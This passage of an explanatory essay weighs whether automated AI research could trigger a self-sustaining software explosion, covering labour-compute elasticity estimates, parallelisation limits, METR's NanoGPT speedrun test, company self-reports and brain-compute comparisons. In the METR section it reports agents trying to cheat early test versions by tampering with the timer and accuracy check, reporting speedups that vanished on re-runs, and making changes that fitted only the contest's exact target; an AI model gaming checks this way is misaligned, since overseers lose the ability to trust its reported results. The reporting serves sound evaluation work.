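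where *w* is the wage and *p* the price of compute. If wages double relative to compute prices, an elasticity of 2 implies four times as much compute per researcher, and an elasticity of 0.5 implies only 1.4 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They count 27 company-years, although these ranges add up to 25. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They based the price of compute on what cloud providers charge to rent the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for chip speed.

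Reliable wage data were available only from financial statements, which covered DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The rest of the pay data was estimated from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports, on the assumption that salary makes up 40% of total compensation.

Research compute was the weakest measure. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu divided Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three for every company in every year. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that experiments and other development work cost OpenAI about nine times as much as final runs. The method relies on changes over time within each company, so a constant error would matter little, but the true ratio has probably changed since 2014, when DeepMind was training small game-playing systems.

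The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two appear to be strong substitutes. If this estimate is right, a laboratory with fixed chips and a huge automated workforce could keep speeding up its research.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of models. Improving a large model may require experiments of nearly that size, which take more compute as models grow. So they replaced compute in the formula with the number of experiments a company could run near the frontier, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

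The two versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over these years, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant input is calculations, they bought more of something that had become cheaper, which one would expect with substitutes. If it is frontier experiments, they kept paying for something that had become more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

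Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for hidden causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

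They describe the results as similar in every case. That is true of the second column, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold for substitutes. An elasticity of 0.89 still allows research effort to increase more than 300-fold at equal weights, so the practical difference is smaller than the theoretical one. The estimate from 2020 onwards also has a standard error of 0.67, too large to rule out a value below 1.

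Whitfill and Wu call the matter open because they cannot tell whether the baseline or the frontier version is right. The baseline uses better data, but if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. In the frontier version, if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never varies in the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also mention the small sample and the possibility that something else, such as researchers getting better at using chips, raised both wages and compute use. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

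### Why large experiments may be necessary

Much of the measured gain in training efficiency comes from methods that work better at larger scale, and small experiments may not reveal their value. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that this makes a software explosion harder. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale, including FlashAttention, together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. For the transformer, which he classes as scale-dependent, he cites gains of 10 to 50 times in large models. He guesses that scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

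This shows that some gains are larger in large models, but not that anyone needed a large model to discover them. The original transformer took roughly 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, less than a ten-millionth of today's largest run. In experiments that used even less compute, Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. A laboratory can train a new design at several small sizes and extrapolate from the results to estimate how it would perform at a large one.

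But such estimates are sometimes wrong. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look unpromising at small scale but work at larger scale. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers would probably have achieved little with GPT-2, and researchers who tested it only at that size could have rejected it.

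If hardware were frozen, companies could still run experiments as large as today's, but the size of those experiments would no longer grow steadily. Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, which would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago.

Large training runs also take calendar time. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A laboratory with fixed chips could train a larger model only by running longer or by taking chips from experiments. If it chose nine-month runs, it would get four generations of models in three years, no matter how many researchers had ideas for the next one.

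### Getting more from the same chips

Automated researchers could respond by running smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if experiments at a thousandth of the frontier size are just as informative, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this raises the speed of progress only once and doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating. The ceiling on effort still applies if σ is below 1. To keep raising it, researchers would have to learn to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller fractions of a full run.

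The gain from choosing experiments better has a similar limit. Suppose one idea in twenty works. If better judgement raises that to one in five, researchers will get four times as many successes from the same chips. Even perfect judgement would yield only a twentyfold gain, unless it also led to better ideas. Researchers could also save compute by stopping failing trials early and checking code carefully before running it.

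Cheaper runs are potentially much more important. If software efficiency *A* doubles, the chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments at a fixed level of capability. Both inputs then grow together, and the standard formula gives

$$R(AK, AL) = A\,R(K, L)$$

so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The bottleneck disappears, and the condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds 1.

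Sceptics reply that useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Better software makes both the experiments and the final run more efficient, so with fixed chips researchers can still run only the same number of experiments that large. If so, the value of σ matters a great deal. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability or need experiments that keep up with the best model they can train.

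Davidson offers a historical argument against the sceptics. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Recent figures fit his description. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and total chip capacity grows 3.3-fold, the number of frontier-sized runs that all those chips could carry out falls by about a third each year.

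This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero for frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a hardware freeze, because companies could run ever larger experiments in absolute terms during the same years, and much of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs. There is no historical example of rapid progress by researchers whose experiments had stopped growing in both size and number.

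### Whether estimates from other industries apply

Some sceptics take σ from studies of labour and capital elsewhere in the economy. The Epoch AI essay that Davidson was answering cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. At equal weights, that value would limit AI research to five or six times its present speed. Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed at roughly 2 to 100 times today's.

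Davidson argues that these numbers are weak evidence about AI research. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. In a small survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as their company's best researcher rather than its median one. Their median answer was sixfold.

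He adds that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory may need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might also find a route to better AI that needs few compute-heavy experiments, such as better scaffolding or models that generate useful data for one another, and only one such route has to work.

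In principle, labour could replace compute entirely, because enough AI researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson accepts that this would be impractical. On fixed hardware it would not help at all, because the researchers also run on chips, and a language model uses vastly more operations to multiply two numbers than a chip uses to multiply them directly.

Davidson bases his own estimate mainly on a thought experiment about how much faster a company's software would improve if it suddenly received trillions of maximally intelligent researchers. He considers a limit on the speedup below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. At equal weights, a limit above thirtyfold means that σ is above about 0.83, and he thinks the true value most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

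The equal weights matter more than he suggests. If compute had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, an elasticity of 0.7 would allow research to become up to 43 times as fast. Someone who shares his intuition about the maximum speed could therefore still accept a much lower elasticity. His intuition comes from thinking the case through and talking to AI researchers, none of whom has seen a case like it.

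He also claims that a σ of 0.83 would give nearly the same results as a σ of 1 early in an explosion. This is true for a tenfold increase in labour, which raises effort 2.8-fold with a σ of 0.83 and 3.2-fold with a σ of 1. But a thousandfold increase raises effort 10-fold instead of 32-fold, which is already a considerable slowdown.

Davidson allows that compute could be an obstacle. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. Anson Ho expects strong bottlenecks, but in his essay for Epoch AI he still gives about a 15% chance of something similar, so their predictions are closer than their arguments suggest.

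### Researchers who get in each other's way

Even with all the compute it could use, a huge automated workforce could run into another limit. The usual growth model allows for duplicated work but assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this assumption implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several successive rounds.

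Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds an input he calls parallelisation technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on a single project. Useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by the number who can work at once using this technology, whichever is smaller.

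The consequences depend on how fast the technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of automated researchers, the usual model needs no change. If it improves more slowly than their number grows, but faster than the software they work on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

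Some of the limit comes from experiments that depend on earlier results. If each round takes a week and the next needs its results, a laboratory gets 52 rounds a year, and extra chips only let it run more experiments in each round. Faster chips would shorten the rounds, but a hardware freeze rules them out. The laboratory could still use some of its software gains to finish each round sooner, as Eth and Davidson argue for training runs.

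The rest comes from coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another. Automated researchers can share code and complete records of their work without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when they replace people. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr, though developers could eventually train AI researchers whose thinking varies more than people's does.

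Trammell doesn't claim that this will prevent or even delay an explosion, and he notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelisation technology improves. But his argument weakens forecasts that rely on *r* alone. Past research teams were small enough that a lack of researchers usually held them back more than a lack of ways to organise them, so their history provides little evidence about a workforce that doubles every few months.

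### The experiment that would settle the elasticity

A laboratory could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing how much progress they make. Because the amounts are random, the result would not depend on why companies chose their budgets. Cunningham and colleagues admit the experiment would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

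However, even a real experiment would reveal very little about σ if it only doubled labour. At equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2. Differences between teams would easily hide gaps that small. With a hundredfold increase in labour, the figures are 2, 10 and 30, which even a crude experiment could tell apart. A company can give a team a hundred times as many AI agents but not a hundred times as many people, so the version with AI labour would be better as well as cheaper.

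The laboratory would need to give some teams more of both inputs to measure how much progress it loses to duplicated work. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to reorganise around their extra labour, since Davidson expects the elasticity to rise when they do. The laboratory would then have to test the winning ideas in a large training run. If it tested them only on small models, it would be assuming that small experiments are enough, which is the main point in dispute.

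Trammell suggests a related test of parallelisation, in which increasingly large groups of AI agents work for a fixed period on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. Researchers could see at what size a group begins to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools let groups grow larger before this happens.

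## How much AI already improves its own software

AI systems already make software more efficient, and their largest reported gains come from tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. On these tasks, an agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) can change code, time it and try again hundreds of times without a person judging each result. AI's effect on research as a whole is harder to measure, because somebody also has to decide which problems deserve staff and chips. Most of the evidence about this effect comes from AI companies describing their own work.

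### Small gains in well-tuned code

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the models then build on the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which Google says recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

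These are Google's own figures, but they describe code that skilled engineers had already worked on and that the company uses every day. The gains are also small. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1% saving equals about two days of that growth.

A 23% gain turned into a 1% gain because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. If a part of a program takes up a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

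$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have made training only about 5% faster. Because of this kind of limit, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI cannot speed up take nearly all the time.

### From 3 times to 52 times

Anthropic runs a speed test on each new version of Claude, its family of AI models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which Anthropic confirms by running the original tests for correct results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4's average speedup was about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach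 a speedup of 4 times.

The size of a speedup like Claude's 52-fold gain depends on how slow the code was to begin with, as in the earlier example of the Python program that ran 60,000 times faster after a rewrite. Most large training runs already use between a fifth and a half of their chips' capacity, so a rewrite that leaves the calculations unchanged could make the training of a leading model at most two to five times faster.

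The formula for partial speed-ups applies here too. If Claude made the code that takes up half of a training run's time 52 times faster, the whole run would be slightly less than twice as fast.

Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speedup. It considers the comparison between models more informative, since they all started from the same code. Claude improved greatly on this task in under a year. The human comparison is weaker because it covers only a few hours of work. It doesn't show how far a specialist would get in a month, and AI companies usually give important code at least that much attention.

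### What agents achieve for their cost

A fairer test would start from code that people have already optimised heavily, and would count what the agent spends. In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR runs such a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. Below that budget the agent achieves more than people would, and above it less.

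METR first estimated the cost of human work. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind the other records, then scaled these estimates up because the model's estimates for the six records with known hours were too low. The result was about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

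That is probably an underestimate. It leaves out the published research that some records drew on, and one contributor reported roughly 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year. For comparison, METR estimates that people put a total of about 1,650 hours of work, or $250,000, into the contest in two years.

METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026, a training run of about 86 seconds. Each model could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments. Afterwards METR re-ran the agents' reported improvements, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster.

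The improvements that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported disappeared in this check. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Of the two newest, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%. Contestants cut training time by 57% from January 2025 to April 2026, so 1.5% equals about eight days of progress at that rate. At METR's estimate of what people cost, $10,000 of their work would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

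The contest's maintainer reviewed the two agents' changes and would have accepted those worth about 60% of Claude's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked a rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where each training step lost time. He would have rejected changes that worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target, such as no longer updating part of the network just before the model reached the required accuracy. He considered much of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help with other models.

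METR explains the agents' early success and later stagnation by comparing their work to picking apples. An agent picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only some of them. Once those are gone, running it again adds little, while a person can still reach the others. If this is right, spending $1 million on an agent that succeeded with $1,000 won't produce a thousand times as much progress.

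The horizons themselves are very uncertain, because they depend on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The improvement of 1% to 1.5% does not depend on this assumption, but it might understate what the agents can do. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to run too many. A better set-up would save money, but METR doubts that it would raise the final speedup much. Earlier agents had also contributed to the record that these agents started from, so some of the improvements they could have found had already been made.

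Starting from an older record causes the opposite problem. In trial runs from a 2024 record, Claude applied later improvements from its training data. Agents also tried to cheat in early versions of the test, so METR moved the timer and the accuracy check into files the agents could not edit.

Research is also unusually easy in this contest, because a full training run takes less than two minutes and the two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That may not hold at an AI company, where a trial can cost millions of dollars. METR also tested agents working alone, and people who use agents well might achieve more than either could alone.

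### What the companies report about whole research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a six-level scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work in August was at this level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

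The figure is entirely self-reported. Anthropic drew it from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. It also calls the index a prototype.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude took over 26% of the staff's work entirely and people did the rest as before, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time and Claude may be doing tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work too. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many researchers it would take to match the roughly 30,000 agents that the company counted at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

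OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition: a system that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI also published a measure of the work it gives to agents, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the measure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

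Evidence about research judgement is more limited. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 in compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

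In another, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged which choice was better. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. These figures overstate how well the models choose compared with researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had done poorly. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

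### What researchers say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Each engineer also merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic considers that figure an even clearer overstatement of the productivity gain, since more code is not the same as more useful work.

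People outside the company gave lower estimates. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times. All such self-reports are questionable. METR's research has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and in a 2025 trial that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experienced software developers were less productive with AI tools.

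Companies nevertheless use staff opinion for important decisions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Claude already scored near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests. When Anthropic later asked about Mythos Preview, four of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

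Even if every researcher did produce four times as much, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because research also needs compute. In the formula from the discussion of fixed hardware, with equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of 1, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort. With a λ of 0.6, this makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. So the staff survey is consistent with Anthropic's system card of September 2026, which reports no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

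### Looking for a speed-up in the results

If AI had greatly accelerated research, models should now be improving faster than before. The usual measure of this improvement is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates models using the method from the "Rosetta Stone" study.

Mythos Preview seemed to be well above the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about the jump, discusses how much of it was real and how much would last. Anthropic may have just trained a larger model, in which case progress might soon return to a slower pace. Anthropic's internal benchmarks may also have given higher scores than Epoch AI's independent tests would have.

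The writer Ramez Naam tried to correct for this by using a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's score to Epoch AI's public scale, and got a less impressive result. His correction is weak evidence because his score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match the published one, though most of the others did. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam makes a broader sceptical case and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, agents have become much better at tests with a clear score without becoming much better at the work that determines how fast a company progresses.

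Todd also warns, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain a jump at the frontier. He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. He adds that compute should become more expensive if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Compute prices may be rising, but growing customer demand could also be the cause.

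### How strong the feedback would have to be

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They divided the feedback loop into three parts and multiplied them:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *r* is the returns to software research, as in the growth model. The second term is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI, and the third is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one.

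For *r*, they assumed that efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

An *r* of 1 means that research effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency, or progress will slow down.

They took the third term from the relation between training compute and ECI scores across many models, which gives about 6.5 points. Doubling efficiency should help a model as much as doubling its compute, so it adds

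$$6.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

These 4.5 points have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Each point must therefore contribute

$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.5} \approx 0.15$$

or roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual contribution, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had since reported a fourfold gain. If they are right, each point contributed

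$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. A doubling of efficiency then raises research effort by about 48%, when it would have to raise it by 100%. To meet the condition over the whole 16 points, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

Nine per cent is a generous estimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point contributed only about 4%. Research effort should also rise by less than the increase in output that the survey asked about, because it depends on compute as well as labour.

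### The weakest inputs

The effect of AI on research effort is the hardest part to measure. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculated a threshold first and then compared it with the surveys. They suggest a randomised trial to measure what researchers gain from a more capable model.

The value of *r* is nearly as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, while research effort still grows threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

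But a tenfold rate does not fit well with 6.5 points per unit. Together they imply that software alone adds 15 points a year, and fivefold growth in training compute should add another 10. Claude took well over a year to gain 16 points from both. Lowering the points per unit to match Claude's actual pace brings the threshold back to around 15%. The calculation is therefore less sensitive to the rate of software progress than it first appears, provided the other numbers change with it.

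Research effort may also be growing faster than the assumed threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. It did not publish the starting level, which may have been tiny. If total effort now grows fivefold a year and efficiency still grows threefold, *r* is 0.68 and the threshold rises to about 23%.

The 6.5-point figure is based on the assumption that better software and more compute are interchangeable. Some of the largest past gains depended on scale, so on fixed chips an efficiency gain might add fewer points than an equal increase in compute. In that case, each point would have to contribute more than 15%.

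### Why the feedback may be getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but they think the feedback is strengthening and do not rule one out in the near future. Their 9% estimate is an average over the period since February 2025, and the benefit was probably uneven. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's productivity doubled over the first 11 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last five. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last five points would have contributed about 14%, close to the threshold.

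The growing use of agents supports this view, because a company would be unlikely to give them so much more of its research compute unless it expected a return. Models have also become more useful on longer problems. In tests that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview and OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, the models generally did better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they had low success rates on complex debugging tasks.

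Cunningham and colleagues, however, expect agents to reach diminishing returns on problems they can optimise by themselves, as they did in the speedrun. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program faster, from broad ones, such as learning efficiently in an unfamiliar setting. AI could keep improving the narrow abilities without much progress in the broad ones, although an agent that is only trying to improve a benchmark might still discover a method that helps with both.

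## How far and how fast software-only improvement could run

A self-sustaining software loop would still reach a limit, because no program can do a researcher's work with the processing power of a pocket calculator. Nobody knows where that limit is. The human brain is the main evidence that today's software is far from it, because a brain learns to do research with much less computation than developers now use to train a large model.

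### The brain as evidence of remaining room

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating how fast a computer must be to match a brain. Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. That is about the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. In thirty years of life, a brain working at that speed performs

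$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 9.5\times10^{8}\ \text{s} \approx 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The largest known training run took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 500 times as much.

The factor of 500 is very uncertain. One of Carlsmith's methods, which counts the signals between neurons and the changes involved in learning, gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The training run would then use between 5 and 50,000 times as much compute as a brain does in thirty years. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that is between one and nearly seven years of growth.

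A brain may also have more than a thousand times the storage of a chip that matches its speed. It contains about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would take 100,000 gigabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adds that evolution shaped the brain's hardware and its way of learning together, while a laboratory with fixed hardware has to work with the chips it owns. Chips have advantages too. Signals travel faster in them than in the brain, and a training algorithm can trace an error back through a whole network and adjust every weight, while a synapse changes only in response to what happens near it.

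The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP figure also leaves out whatever evolution supplied before birth. That cannot have been anything like a trained network, because Davidson and Houlden estimate that the genome could specify at most about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, and the 501 billion parameters of a model like Beam take up 8,000 times as much in a 16-bit format. But evolution may have supplied a good way of learning and some useful expectations about objects, space and other people. People learn much less well when their usual expectations don't help, and programs with such expectations built in by hand can learn simple video games from nearly as little experience as people. A laboratory would have to find its own equivalents in far less time than evolution had.

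The comparison is unfair to the models because their knowledge is broader than a person's. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about medicine, tax law and organic chemistry, and no thirty-year-old can do all of that. Part of the extra computation goes into learning this material, and an AI researcher might not need most of it.

The largest known training run, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, has not produced a model that can do a researcher's whole job. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that the first AI able to automate AI research completely will take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, or 10,000 times the brain's total. Allowing for error, they put the figure at 100 to 1 million times the brain's total. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would be 20 times the size of the largest known run, so the "fixed" hardware in their forecast is well above what that run used.

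### How much better than a brain

Human learning is probably not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list ways software could learn more from the same amount of computation.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Training for longer than a human lifetime allows | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
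| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high figures to about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning, the total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

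The largest item in the list rests on a doubtful extrapolation. The Chinchilla rule for language models recommends about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter and a person takes in one piece of data a second, a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> parameters and sees only 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in thirty years. By this rule it is far too large for its training. A smaller network trained on more data could then match it with about 10<sup>4.5</sup> times less computation, or 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. With *P* parameters, 20*P* pieces of data and six operations per parameter for each of them,

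$$6 \times P \times 20P = 3\times10^{19} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx 5\times10^{8}$$

So the extrapolation implies that a network a third the size of GPT-2 could match a person after training on ten billion pieces of data. That is hard to believe unless people learn far more from a second of experience than a network learns from a word of text, in which case the rule does not apply. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may scale quite differently. Without this item, the gains still multiply to between 700 and 900 million, but nobody has measured any of them.

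### Two views of the remaining slack

The brain shows that a much better algorithm may exist, but not how hard it is to find. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes an old dispute about this.

Some researchers think that work on a machine-learning problem soon approaches the best efficiency the available data and hardware allow, unless someone invents a quite different approach. Byrnes loosely associates this view with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the AI of 2017 in about three years, or 60 person-years, if they had a large budget and all the other technology of 2017.

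Others think that any such problem allows a great many improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Consistent with this view, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that companies often find improvements worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. He guessed that these together raise efficiency fourfold a year. Byrnes calculates that seven years at this rate would amount to 16,000-fold, which he finds implausible, although Amodei gave fourfold only as the current rate.

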